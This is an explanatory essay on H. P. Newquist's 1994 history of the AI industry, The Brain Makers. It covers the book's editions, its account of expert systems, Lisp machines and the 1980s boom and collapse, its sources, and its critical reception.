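# H. P. Newquist's "The Brain Makers" (1994): its argument, structure and sources

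## The book, its author and the industry it describes

*The Brain Makers* is a history of artificial intelligence (AI) by the American business journalist Harvey P. Newquist. Sams Publishing of Indianapolis released it in spring 1994 as a 488-page hardback at $24.95, with the subtitle *Genius, Ego, and Greed in the Quest for Machines That Think*. Newquist begins with the mechanical men of ancient times, then covers the British mathematician Alan Turing and the American laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s. His main subject is the 1980s, when AI researchers left their universities to found companies. Investors backed these companies heavily, but most of them failed.

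Readers in 1994 agreed that the book was mainly about the AI industry of the 1980s. Nagle (1994) announced it on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and called it an exposé of the AI business in that decade. Six days later, Jorn Barger posted a year-by-year synopsis in the same discussion and remarked that the book could have been titled "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave his review in *AI Magazine* a similar title, *The Great 1980s AI Bubble* (1994), and wrote that the "real story" began in the 1980s.

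Newquist wrote for people with no technical training. According to the jacket text, which he reprints on his page for *The Brain Makers*, readers need only "sit back and read", and in the story of man and machines "man is the real story".

Newquist came to the subject as a trade journalist and industry analyst. Through the 1980s he covered the AI companies in magazine columns and his own newsletter, and on his web page *Artificial Intelligence* he says he put what he had learned in ten years of that work into the book. He covered the business of AI: who founded the firms, who funded them and what they managed to sell.

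### Editions, and a book with nearly the same name

Newquist's website names Macmillan as the publisher of the 1994 hardback because Sams was an imprint of Macmillan's computer-book business. The book had no electronic edition for more than twenty years; Google Books still listed none in May 2016. The Relayer Group then issued an e-book that added *The History of Artificial Intelligence* before the original subtitle. Barnes & Noble dates the e-book to 26 February 2021, but Apple had an earlier release, listed as 12 December 2018 with Newquist as the seller.

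It is unclear how much the text changed. The only sign of added material is a sentence in the new blurb that brings the story up to 2015, when AI "came roaring back". Neither shop mentions a new chapter, a preface or a revision. Apple lists 861 pages, but this is weak evidence of added text because an e-book's page count depends on how the software lays it out. The 1994 reviews and Barger's synopsis all describe the hardback.

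Newquist's book is easy to confuse with David H. Freedman's *Brainmakers*, which Simon & Schuster published the same spring, in April 1994. Moravec posted a warning about the two titles within hours of Nagle's announcement. Freedman, a science writer, reports on laboratory research into brain-like machines. Publishers Weekly's review highlighted a six-legged robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that learned by moving around, and Japanese scientists who filmed signals passing between neurons in the brains of live rats.

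Freedman also makes a scientific argument that programs built from hand-written rules are a dead end for machine intelligence, and that neural networks, which learn from examples, will succeed where they failed. Moravec summarised and rejected this argument in *Thinking Nets*, replying that most working programs of the day mixed several methods. Newquist's book deals with the firms that sold rule-based programs and with the computers that ran them.

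### Expert systems and shells

In his review, Moravec found Newquist's descriptions of people and events good, "if glib", but his technical explanations "ranging from poor to inane". That is a reason to look elsewhere for an account of those products, which engineers and researchers of the period explained more carefully.

Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the start-ups' commercial record, distinguishes makers of special computers, such as Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc. (LMI), from firms that sold AI programming languages, such as Gold Hill, and firms that sold expert systems software. Their customers were large corporations, many of which also set up their own AI groups. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts the investment at around a billion dollars in 1985 alone.

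An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules collected from human specialists. The jacket of Newquist's book mentions the approval of credit card purchases as one use of AI, and an invented example from that trade shows the principle:

1. If a purchase costs more than ten times what the cardholder usually spends, then the purchase is unusual.
2. If the purchase is unusual and the cardholder has never used the card in that country, then theft is likely.
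3. If theft is likely, then a clerk should telephone the cardholder before approving the purchase.

Suppose a woman who usually spends about $40 at a time buys a $900 camera on her first trip to Portugal. The price satisfies the first rule, so the program adds "the purchase is unusual" to its stock of facts. That fact and the country together satisfy the second rule, whose conclusion satisfies the third. The program connects the price of a camera with a telephone call by chaining the rules, although no single rule links the two.

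A program can also run the chain in the other direction. It starts by asking whether the clerk should telephone, finds that rule 3 would settle this, looks for a rule that concludes "theft is likely", and continues until it reaches facts that it can look up or request from the user. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) explain in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* that MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, worked mostly in this backward direction. A session was therefore a consultation in which the physician answered questions about the patient. Many of MYCIN's rules carried a number for the strength of the evidence. For example, if an organism was gram-negative (a matter of how it reacts to a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, MYCIN concluded with a weight of 0.6 that it belonged to the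 genus *Bacteroides*.

Buchanan and Shortliffe divide such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which chains them. The engine contains nothing about medicine or credit cards, so a company can take the rules out and sell what is left. The industry called this product a shell, and customers filled it with their own rules. The Stanford group made an early one, EMYCIN, from MYCIN. IntelliCorp's KEE was among the best-known commercial shells, and by 1986, according to Barger's synopsis, Paperback Software was selling one for $99.

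The same division made shells a difficult business. A bank that bought a shell got the part it could have bought anywhere, but still had no rules. Somebody had to interview the bank's best fraud investigators and turn what they knew into if-then rules, which the industry called knowledge engineering. Senator argues that the tools "turned out not to be a viable business" because this work was the major cost of any expert system and customers wanted programs with the knowledge already inside.

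The finished systems had limits too. With the three rules above, the program would flag the camera even if the woman had told her bank about the trip, because no rule mentions trips. An engineer can add one, and then another for people who move abroad, but each new rule has to be checked against the rest. Senator says buyers lost faith partly because programs were brittle in this way at the edges of their knowledge, expensive to maintain and unable to learn. He also points out that some systems solved problems that mattered little to their users. Diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's job.

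### Lisp and the Lisp machine

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy created in 1958. Lisp works with symbols and lists of symbols, while Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing, works chiefly with numbers. *Lisp Machines Come Out of the Lab* (Creeger, 1983) gives the example of the list (THROW (THE BIG RED) BALL), which the computer stores as six linked pairs of pointers. Each pair gives the location of one item and of the rest of the list. A programmer can insert a word by changing a pointer or two, without moving anything else in memory.

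Lisp programs have the same form as Lisp data. This was very convenient for expert systems, because a rule could be part of the running program and also text that the program could display or edit. The MYCIN team chose Lisp for this reason. Buchanan and Shortliffe write that the team was more concerned with "saving days during program development than with saving seconds at run ...".

Lisp programs ran slowly, which mattered to anyone who wanted to sell them. One cause was that a Lisp variable can hold any type of data. In Fortran, the type of each variable is fixed before the program runs, so the computer can simply add. Lisp has a single add operation for every kind of number, so the computer must check the types of the values while the program runs. Matthews, Manuel and Krueger (1986), three engineers at Texas Instruments, explain that it must also stop with an error message if, say, a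 program tries to add a list to an integer. On an ordinary computer, these checks took extra instructions.

Lisp also placed heavy demands on memory. A Lisp program takes new memory as it needs it, and the system must periodically find and reclaim memory no longer in use, a process known as garbage collection. Creeger attributes much of the delay to frequent pauses for garbage collection, and adds that Lisp programs could outgrow the memory of even large computers. Researchers also shared those computers. According to the MIT designers' 1977 *LISP Machine Progress Report*, most serious Lisp work had run on the PDP-10, a large machine from the Digital Equipment Corporation.

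Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, proposed a way out. Greenblatt (1974), in *The Lisp Machine*, outlined a computer for a single user, at about $70,000, that would run very large Lisp programs and would be as fast at three in the afternoon as at three in the morning. Its unit of memory was a word of 32 bits, which he divided as follows:

| Bits | Use |
|---|---|
| 23 | the value itself, or a pointer to it |
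| 5 | the type of the data |
| 2 | how to find the rest of the list |
| 1 | a mark for garbage collection |
| 1 | free for the programmer |

The five type bits labeled each value with its type, so the hardware could check types without using software. Later Symbolics machines checked types while doing the arithmetic. The two list bits saved memory. An ordinary list element needed two words, one for the item and one for a pointer to the next element. If the elements were stored side by side, the list bits could indicate that the next element was in the next word. This made the pointer unnecessary, so a list of *n* elements fitted into *n* words instead of 2*n*.

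A Lisp machine was a computer built to run Lisp fast. Symbolics and LMI both grew out of the MIT project, and Texas Instruments and Xerox sold Lisp machines as well. Sellers argued that the machines saved programmers' time. Creeger reports that LMI wrote the design software for its own Lambda computer in under two man-years, where traditional methods would have taken an estimated 50 to 100. Creeger was LMI's director of marketing, and the larger figure is a guess about a project that nobody carried out. But the researchers at Stanford, who had no machine to sell, had praised the same flexibility, so the advantage was real even if the ratio was wrong. The case for special hardware was weaker in the long run because it held only while general-purpose computers ran Lisp poorly.

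### The "AI winter"

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations. The phrase predates the collapse that Newquist describes. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel on whether the public, business and the military expected too much of AI. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the discussion. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that, five years later, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed because its self-driving vehicles did not work, and that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build intelligent computers, had led nowhere. In this scenario, every start-up had also failed, and researchers were renaming their projects to keep their grants.

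Drew McDermott said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some". Later accounts often credit the term to two other panellists, Roger Schank and John McDermott, but Drew McDermott was already attributing it to others. The term was modelled on "nuclear winter", and he repeated a joke that nuclear winter must be what happens when funding for nuclear weapons runs out. He did not think his scenario was likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

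Schank, who was also at Yale and ran his own AI companies, was gloomier. He told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems firms and believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew and behaved just like that person. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. Schank worried most about large corporations, where he saw AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that when those groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the officials who funded AI research.

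In Barger's synopsis of *The Brain Makers*, the entry "'AI Winter' sets in" stands under 1987, three years after the panel met.

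## The story the book tells and how it is arranged

Newquist tells the story in roughly chronological order. This outline comes from the jacket text, Moravec's review, Barger's synopsis and passages that other writers quote or cite by page.

The synopsis lists 93 events, and 64 of them (69 per cent) date from 1980 or later:

| Period | Events listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1979 | 29 | 31% |
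| 1980–1983 | 14 | 15% |
| 1984–1986 | 24 | 26% |
| 1987–1993 | 25 | 27% |
| "1985–present" | 1 | 1% |

This count could exaggerate the book's emphasis on the 1980s, because Barger chose what to list and started only in 1953. When another Usenet reader asked about gaps in the early history, Barger replied that the book had plenty of "predictable" material on Mary Shelley, Ada Lovelace and Edgar Allan Poe, none of which he had listed. But the page numbers give almost the same result. Phillips cites the book from page 45 for the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, and pages 151 to 153 for the start of Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1981. Of the book's 488 pages, about 9 per cent therefore cover everything before Dartmouth and 69 per cent cover what came after the Japanese announcement. Barger's joke about "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble" and Moravec's remark that the real story begins in the 1980s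 fairly describe the book's emphasis.

### Mechanical men, Dartmouth and the first laboratories

Newquist's early examples include the sacred statues of ancient Egypt, a talking brass head that the medieval friar Roger Bacon made, according to legend, and the automata of the 18th-century French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. He then covers Charles Babbage's calculating engines and Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a person exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a human. According to the jacket text, the book also covers popular fiction and film, and the synopsis says that Stanley Kubrick's *2001* introduced AI to a mass audience.

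The organised field starts with two young mathematicians, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. In Barger's synopsis, Claude Shannon of Bell Labs gives them summer jobs in 1953, and three years later the Rockefeller Foundation pays for their conference at Dartmouth College. Phillips says the conference produced little except the name "artificial intelligence". Minsky and McCarthy founded the AI laboratory at MIT in 1959, and McCarthy soon left to start another at Stanford. In 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), gave the MIT group about $2 million, with few conditions on how to spend it.

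On page 69, Newquist describes a problem these researchers faced. If nobody knew how humans think, he asks, "how can we get a machine to think like a human?" He adds that most researchers thought this a minor problem and expected to overcome it within years. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

Muehlhauser, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original predictions to see how optimistic the field had been. Some of the founders fit Newquist's description. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. But the most extreme forecast of the period is doubtful. Minsky supposedly told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British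 and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also cites, only 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. The survey did not ask about understanding the human mind, so it does not directly test the passage, but it suggests that "most researchers" describes the founders better than the field they had built by 1972.

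### The funding cuts of 1966 to 1976

The early optimism led to funding cuts, first for machine translation. The CIA had begun paying for a translation project in 1956. Ten years later ALPAC, a committee of the US National Research Council, reported that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. The council had spent some $20 million by then, and it stopped funding the work. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the mathematical limits of simple neural networks, and funding for research on such networks largely ended too.

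The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government in 1973. One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten options at every step has a hundred possible plans to examine after two steps and ten billion after ten. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one. The government withdrew its support from all but a few universities, and Phillips estimates that British AI took ten years to recover.

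According to Barger, DARPA also stopped funding Shakey, a mobile robot built in California, in 1972, and research on speech understanding in 1976. DARPA had hoped for a computer that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but Carnegie Mellon University's system recognised words only if the speaker put them in a particular order. Other histories date the cancellation of the Carnegie Mellon contract, worth $3 million a year, to 1974.

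The cuts lead into the main part of the book. Phillips writes that American AI researchers began to look to industry to continue their work, citing pages 76 to 151 of *The Brain Makers*.

Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were for AI. Muehlhauser found that some date a first AI winter from about 1973, but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" and thinks the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Membership of the AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. The cuts seem to have hurt a handful of large laboratories but not most of the field. Newquist's link between the cuts and the companies may still hold, because several of the founders in his story came from those laboratories.

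### The first companies and the alarm over Japan

The first two companies in Barger's synopsis date from 1975. Larry Harris started Artificial Intelligence Corporation to sell programs that handled ordinary English, and Nestor set out to develop neural networks. Roger Schank followed in 1979 with Cognitive Systems and, according to the synopsis, insisted on a BMW "for safety". Meanwhile, expert systems were producing results a business could measure. PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI, located a vein of molybdenum in 1978. XCON, which Carnegie Mellon developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which components each customer's computer order needed. It was saving about $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

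Governments joined in after 1981, when the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi announced the Fifth Generation project. Japan's trade ministry set aside $850 million for machines that would hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the project in a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, and Feigenbaum appeared on Merv Griffin's television talk show. Phillips says that Feigenbaum "aimed to scare his readers into action" and that the fears proved unfounded. Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded the expert systems firms Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

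American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that pooled research on AI, chip design and the way people use computers. Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency, became its head in 1983. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project at MCC in 1984 to try to give a computer common sense by entering everyday facts by hand. DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme according to Barger's synopsis. Britain and the European Community also set up programmes.

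Newquist follows the Japanese project to its end on June 1, 1992, which came "not with a successful roar, but with a whimper". Barger's entry for that year also uses the word "whimper", a small sign that the synopsis stays close to the text. Phillips mentions that the scholar J. Marshall Unger saw the project differently, arguing in 1987 that Japan's real motive was the trouble Western computers had with its writing system.

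### The boom of 1984 to 1986 and the collapse

In Barger's synopsis, the boom begins with the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, which brought the field to the attention of investors. From then until 1986, corporations put some $50 million into AI start-ups, a small part of the billion dollars or more that they were spending on AI by 1985. According to Newquist, most of that billion went to their own AI departments. In 1986 Teknowledge sold shares to the public "amid wild optimism", IBM brought out AI products, and new firms formed to sell neural networks.

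The synopsis also describes signs of trouble in the same years. AI firms discovered in 1984 that their sales and marketing people were "seriously clueless". General Motors and Campbell's Soup found in 1985 that they could run expert systems without Lisp machines. Xerox won a $20 million contract for Lisp machines, but the customer later cancelled it.

The decline took about six years and did not affect everyone at once. Barger dates the start of the "AI Winter", the failure of the Lisp machine market and a run of bankruptcies to 1987, but he puts the peak of AI revenues, at $1 billion, in 1988. The "winter" of 1987 was therefore mainly a hardware crisis, and the industry as a whole kept selling for another year. The mood at the annual conferences also changed more slowly. The 1988 meeting in Minneapolis was the "last hurrah" for the parties, and the next two, in Detroit and Boston, resembled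 a wake.

Government funding shrank at about the same time. Other histories report that Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI out of much of the Strategic Computing Initiative. Gold Hill closed in 1990, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

### Greenblatt, Noftsker and the two Lisp machine companies

Symbolics and its rival LMI appear in all these stages. In a single line under 1980, Barger records that Greenblatt and a partner named Jacobson started LMI and that Russell Noftsker started Symbolics. The details of the quarrel come from other sources, including Steven Levy's *Hackers* (1984), which is sympathetic to MIT's programmers.

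Both men came from the MIT laboratory. Greenblatt had written a chess program that in 1967 beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI. The synopsis dates his first working Lisp machine, CONS, to 1976. Noftsker had been the laboratory's administrator from 1965 to 1973 and then ran a small company. By 1979 the MIT group had built more than 30 Lisp machines, and outsiders who had seen them wanted to buy their own.

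Greenblatt and Noftsker agreed that there should be a company, but not on how to finance it. Greenblatt wanted to rely on orders. Some customers would pay in advance, the income from the first few machines would pay for the next ones, and the founders would keep control. Noftsker wanted a large sum from venture capitalists, who would control the company in return. According to Levy, Greenblatt also insisted on being in charge, and several colleagues refused to work under him. The talks broke down in February 1979. Most of the group sided with Noftsker, who promised Greenblatt a year's head start.

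Eight months later, Greenblatt still had no company. Alexander Jacobson, a consultant from the Control Data Corporation who needed a Lisp machine for his own project, then drew up business plans, found a board and helped to pay for the launch. By most accounts LMI began in 1979, a year earlier than in Barger's synopsis, and it was funded mainly by customer orders. Symbolics followed in April 1980 and hired 14 people from the laboratory, while LMI hired none.

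Each company first sold a version of the MIT machine. Symbolics sold about 100 at $70,000 each and put its effort into a new design, the 3600, a refrigerator-sized computer that arrived in 1983, a year late. According to Barger's synopsis, the Symbolics engineer Howard Cannon saved the company by building the prototypes, and the "hype" for the new machine drove LMI "into arms of TI" (Texas Instruments). The synopsis does not explain how, but the likely reason is that customers who expected a better computer soon had cause to postpone buying from LMI, which depended on orders.

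Texas Instruments bought a stake in LMI in 1983, after LMI had run out of money. It also licensed the design of LMI's new computer, the Lambda, and used it to develop its own Lisp machine, the Explorer. In 1984 Texas Instruments took MIT's contract for Lisp machines away from Symbolics. LMI sold about 200 Lambdas in all. In 1986 the team behind its expert system PICON left to found a company called Gensym, and in 1987 LMI went bankrupt with its next computer unfinished.

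At Symbolics, the investors used the control Noftsker had been willing to give them. The board removed him as president for two months in 1984, and again in late 1986. In early 1988 it dismissed both Noftsker and Brian Sear, the chief executive it had brought in. In one account, the two men fought over whether to lower prices; in another, they fought over whether the company's future lay in software or hardware. In the synopsis, the managers who replaced them "flounder". The company also had expensive long-term leases in California from the boom years.

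How each company was financed shaped how it failed. LMI had no investors and ran short of cash, as such a company easily can. Symbolics was controlled by its investors and threw out its founder. But financing can hardly explain why both companies failed, since they raised money in opposite ways and lost the same market.

The feud also explains an entry in Barger's synopsis that seems out of place, a $240,000 grant from the MacArthur Foundation to the programmer Richard Stallman in 1990. Stallman had stayed at the MIT laboratory and spent 1982 and 1983 writing his own versions of Symbolics' improvements to the Lisp machine software, so that the company would not have a monopoly on them. In 1984 he began GNU, a free operating system, which he traces to this dispute.

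### AI in 1994

*Omni* magazine described the story as AI's "rise and fall and gradual redemption", a line Newquist reprints on his web page. The redemption takes up little of Barger's synopsis. AICorp goes public in 1990 and Kurzweil AI in 1993, and in one final line Barger mentions "many other expert-systems success stories" since 1985. Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had shut down, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993. To him, AI's immediate commercial future seemed to rest "in part on the continued success of neural networks".

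AI programs remained in use inside ordinary businesses. The jacket text lists airline scheduling and tax fraud detection. Moravec wrote that hundreds of traditional companies were using AI techniques in-house, for example in geological exploration and factory scheduling.

The journalist Michael Swaine found something similar at the AAAI conference in Seattle in August 1994. His report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a phrase he had come across, "the rise and fall and gradual redemption of artificial intelligence". That is almost exactly *Omni*'s wording, though he names neither the magazine nor the book. The market for AI tools looked poor to him, with few vendors left. One Lisp vendor, Franz, had just announced that it was buying another, Lucid, which a team dismissed by Symbolics had founded.

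The applications looked healthier. At Lockheed, the aerospace company, workers had to load parts of different shapes and materials into an oven so that all would cure properly. The specialists could not state the rules that an ordinary expert system would need, but they remembered which loads had worked. Two Lockheed researchers therefore built Clavier, a program that reasons from past cases. Swaine reports that it saved thousands of dollars a month and that Lockheed was negotiating to license it to other firms. He also points out that the conference selected only successful applications, so Clavier is evidence that AI could save money but does not show how often it did.

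Some of the software companies in Seattle used AI without telling their customers. On one panel, several vendors said AI techniques sometimes gave them an advantage over competitors, but they saw no benefit in mentioning it. The head of Red Pepper Software, which was just as quiet about its own products, asked whether this silence was hurting AI's reputation and, with it, funding for the academic research the companies relied on.

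## Where the material comes from

Newquist reported on the AI companies while they were still in business. He edited a newsletter, *AI Trends*, for ten years, starting in 1984. He also wrote columns for *Computerworld*, a weekly for people who ran corporate computer departments, and for two specialist magazines, *AI Expert* and *Expert Systems Journal*. In 1987 he chaired two industry conferences. On his web page *Artificial Intelligence*, he estimates his output at a million words or more. He also says there that he wrote more about AI in those ten years than anyone else on the planet, which is impossible to check.

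He also wrote a yearly survey of the whole industry, which DM Data published. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, then MIT students, quotes the 1988 edition several times. In that edition, Newquist estimated that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, possibly more than there were experienced Lisp programmers, which he called "frightening." He warned AI companies that they would not survive into the 1990s unless they served corporate data-processing departments. He also wrote that Lisp machines were so expensive that users were bound to look elsewhere, and Sun and Apollo were already selling them general-purpose workstations.

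Newquist was criticising the companies six years before the book came out, while many of them were still trading. This took little foresight, because the Lisp machine market had already begun to fall in 1987.

Newquist probably reused some of his journalism in the book. In April 1987 he wrote in *AI Expert* about American Express, which had hired the software firm Inference to build a program that helped staff decide whether to approve card purchases. Phillips cites pages 401 and 402 of *The Brain Makers* for the same project, including the detail that the first prototype had 520 rules and took six months.

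Other journalists used Newquist as an expert. The jacket text lists the *Wall Street Journal*, *Forbes*, *Newsweek*, *USA Today* and the *New York Times* among the publications that cited him. Ronald Rosenberg covered the same companies for the *Boston Globe*. In December 1988 he wrote "AI Alley's Longest Winter"; "AI Alley" was the local name for the cluster of AI firms around Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He also wrote the paper's June 1994 article on the book. In its headline, an "industry observer" gives AI's days of glory "an official record". The *Globe* praise that Newquist reprints on his website is almost identical to that headline.

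### What he saw, heard and read

Newquist could have seen some of the book's events himself, especially the conferences. In Barger's synopsis, the 1985 meeting at the University of California, Los Angeles "wallows in marketing excesses". Many other people attended and could have contradicted Newquist's account.

Newquist must have relied on people who told him what happened inside the companies. Phillips cites the book for a story that in 1984 Noftsker, who needed sales on the books at Symbolics, shipped computers that did not work and had them repaired afterwards. The accusation is serious, and it matters whether it came from an engineer who repaired the machines, a director who wanted Noftsker out, or a competitor. The departures of 1988 present a similar difficulty. In Barger's synopsis, Symbolics "fires" Noftsker and Sear, but Phillips, relying on the same book, writes that the two men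 took their quarrel to the board and both decided to resign.

Many of the figures probably came from documents. IntelliCorp, Symbolics and Teknowledge all sold shares to the public, so they had to publish accounts, and large corporations usually announced their investments in start-ups. Phillips cites pages 304 to 307 for several of these investments. In 1984, for example, the Digital Equipment Corporation paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, an expert systems firm founded by four Carnegie Mellon scientists.

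Other newsletters suggest how the trade gathered its information. According to a Usenet reader's summary, the *Spang Robinson Report* for March 1987 contained an interview with an executive of the software firm Ashton-Tate, a two-page table of companies' products and plans, and news of sales and takeovers. *Where Does the U.S. Expert System Market Stand Now?*, another newsletter's review of 1989, explains how the staff arrived at its market figures. They asked selected companies about their use of expert systems, reviewed old notes, telephoned a few people with "discreet questions", looked at other estimates, and then "massaged" the data.

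The $1 billion that Barger gives for AI revenues in 1988 is probably an estimate of this kind, though Newquist may have been more careful. Phillips found that reputable magazines printed very different totals for the same year. She compares forecasts for 1990 with the industry's actual revenues, which she puts at around $400 million. Part of the gap may come from what each analyst counted as AI.

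It is unclear whether the book has notes, a bibliography or a list of interviews. Neither the jacket text nor Moravec's review mentions any. Phillips cites the book in more than 50 footnotes and lists her own 22 interviews, but she never traces any of Newquist's claims to a person or document. A reader of these sources alone can guess that a share price came from a filing and an account of a boardroom quarrel from a participant, but cannot confirm either.

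### What insiders are good for, and the risks

Insiders knew things that no press release would have contained, such as who had fallen out with whom and where the money had gone. This was useful even to Phillips, who was at MIT, where several of the founders had worked, and who interviewed Feigenbaum, Thomas Knight of Symbolics and the heads of several other companies. In her thesis, she singled out *The Brain Makers* among the books she had used and relied on it for foundings, resignations and deals.

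But people from these companies often remembered the same events differently, and some still held grudges. Richard Stallman, who reimplemented Symbolics' software improvements at MIT, says he stopped looking at the company's code and worked only from its release notes. A former Symbolics programmer replied that he and his colleagues had caught Stallman looking at the code several times. Accounts of less bitter matters differ too. Symbolics designed its computers in Massachusetts and built them in California. Knight told Phillips that this had worked even better than expected, while Graylin and colleagues found that investors had objected to it and that it made raising money harder.

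A trade journalist also depends on people who want publicity. Palladian Software, a Cambridge firm that sold financial advice programs, was easy to write about. In 1987 its founder, Philip Cooper, put up a billboard that listed AI Alley with the Garden of Eden, Plymouth Rock and Kitty Hawk as "Great Beginnings", beside a picture of himself and his employees. Phillips cites 14 pages about Palladian in Newquist's book, although the company's yearly revenue probably never exceeded $3 million.

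Despite the attention, the coverage was unflattering. In Barger's synopsis, Cooper "spends money like no one else", releases a product "despite tons of bugs" and resigns in 1987 because the software does not work. Cooper gave Phillips a different explanation in 1998, saying that Palladian had tied itself too closely to Lisp and that its product cost too much. As a founder, he had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. But Newquist, who writes on page 355 that Carnegie Group bought one of Palladian's programs for $30,000 and could not make it work, omits that Carnegie was selling a version for personal computers at $4,000 by 1990.

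Newquist also had a stake, because his newsletter, surveys and conferences depended on there being an AI industry. This could have tempted him to count too many companies as part of it. He told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics was "the preeminent AI company", while Noftsker insisted to them that "we were never an AI company". Symbolics' 1985 annual report supports Newquist, since the company said there that it wanted to lead in computers that "facilitate the use of artificial intelligence". Noftsker was speaking long after AI had gone out of fashion with investors.

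Newquist's stake does not seem to have made him lenient. Nagle wrote that the book mentioned all the major players and that they were "generally, trashed". By 1994 Newquist also had less reason to protect his sources. Many of the companies were gone, and during the 1990s he became editor-in-chief of a guitar magazine.

### Moravec on what the book leaves out

Moravec complained that Newquist saw AI only from the executives' point of view. Research laboratories and factory floors, he wrote, were "simply not on Harvey Newquist's beat". According to his review, Stanford University appears in the book through the companies that Feigenbaum founded, and McCarthy's laboratory there is "a nonentity". The book dismisses the work of Allen Newell, who had helped found the field and was still leading research on reasoning programs at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. It also omits Mathematica, Stephen Wolfram's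 successful mathematics program.

The book's neglect of McCarthy's laboratory matters most because Newquist may have missed a close precedent for his own story. Moravec says the laboratory set off a boom in robotics about five years before the boom in expert systems. He says companies making small assembly robots and industrial vision systems failed just as such robots were becoming essential to factories around the world.

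Barger's synopsis gives Moravec's complaint some support. It last mentions McCarthy when he founds the Stanford laboratory in 1963, while Feigenbaum appears in four later entries. It omits Newell, Mathematica and the robot companies. However, Barger was selective, and he answered "Nope" when asked whether the book ignored Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon. Moravec could still be right, since the book could mention Newell but dismiss his work.

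Barger's entry for 1965 looks like stronger evidence. It says that Feigenbaum "takes over SAIL", the Stanford AI Laboratory, which is wrong. McCarthy directed the laboratory until 1980. Feigenbaum arrived at Stanford in 1965, took charge of the university's computation centre and built up his own research group. A history that confused the two men's roles would indeed present Stanford from Feigenbaum's point of view.

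But the mistake may be Barger's. He was summarizing a long book in single lines, and "takes over" could have come from a sentence about the computation centre. Phillips, citing pages 45 to 75, credits McCarthy with founding the laboratory and mentions no takeover. Other lines in the synopsis are also inaccurate. Barger places the robot Shakey at Stanford, although it belonged to SRI, which separated from the university in 1970, and he dates the film *2001* to 1969, a year late.

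The gaps are mostly what one would expect from Newquist's sources. Newell's research was, in Moravec's word, "unmarketed". It had no sales staff, investors or share price, so a business newsletter had little to report about it.

### "Poor to inane"

Moravec gives no example of the technical explanations he disliked, so it is hard to tell how bad they were or which technologies they concerned. Phillips's thesis gives his criticism some indirect support. She wrote that the book "does not analyze too deeply" why events happened, and she promised a more technical approach. She relied on engineers and scientific articles to explain expert systems and Lisp machines, and used Newquist mainly for the business history.

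The weakness affects some parts of the book more than others. Newquist did not need to understand how a Lisp processor worked to see that a Sun workstation was cheaper and that customers were buying it, but judging whether Palladian's program was fundamentally flawed or only unfinished would have required more technical knowledge.

Moravec's own technical history was shaky. He dated *Perceptrons* to 1965, four years too early, and wrote that John Hopfield showed how to train three-layer networks in 1983. Hopfield's paper came out in 1982 and described a different kind of network, one that recalls stored patterns. The training method for networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Barger's synopsis has the correct years for both *Perceptrons* and Hopfield, so the book Moravec was reviewing probably had them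 too. His errors don't make Newquist's explanations any better, but they are a reason not to rely on a two-page review alone to judge the book's accuracy.

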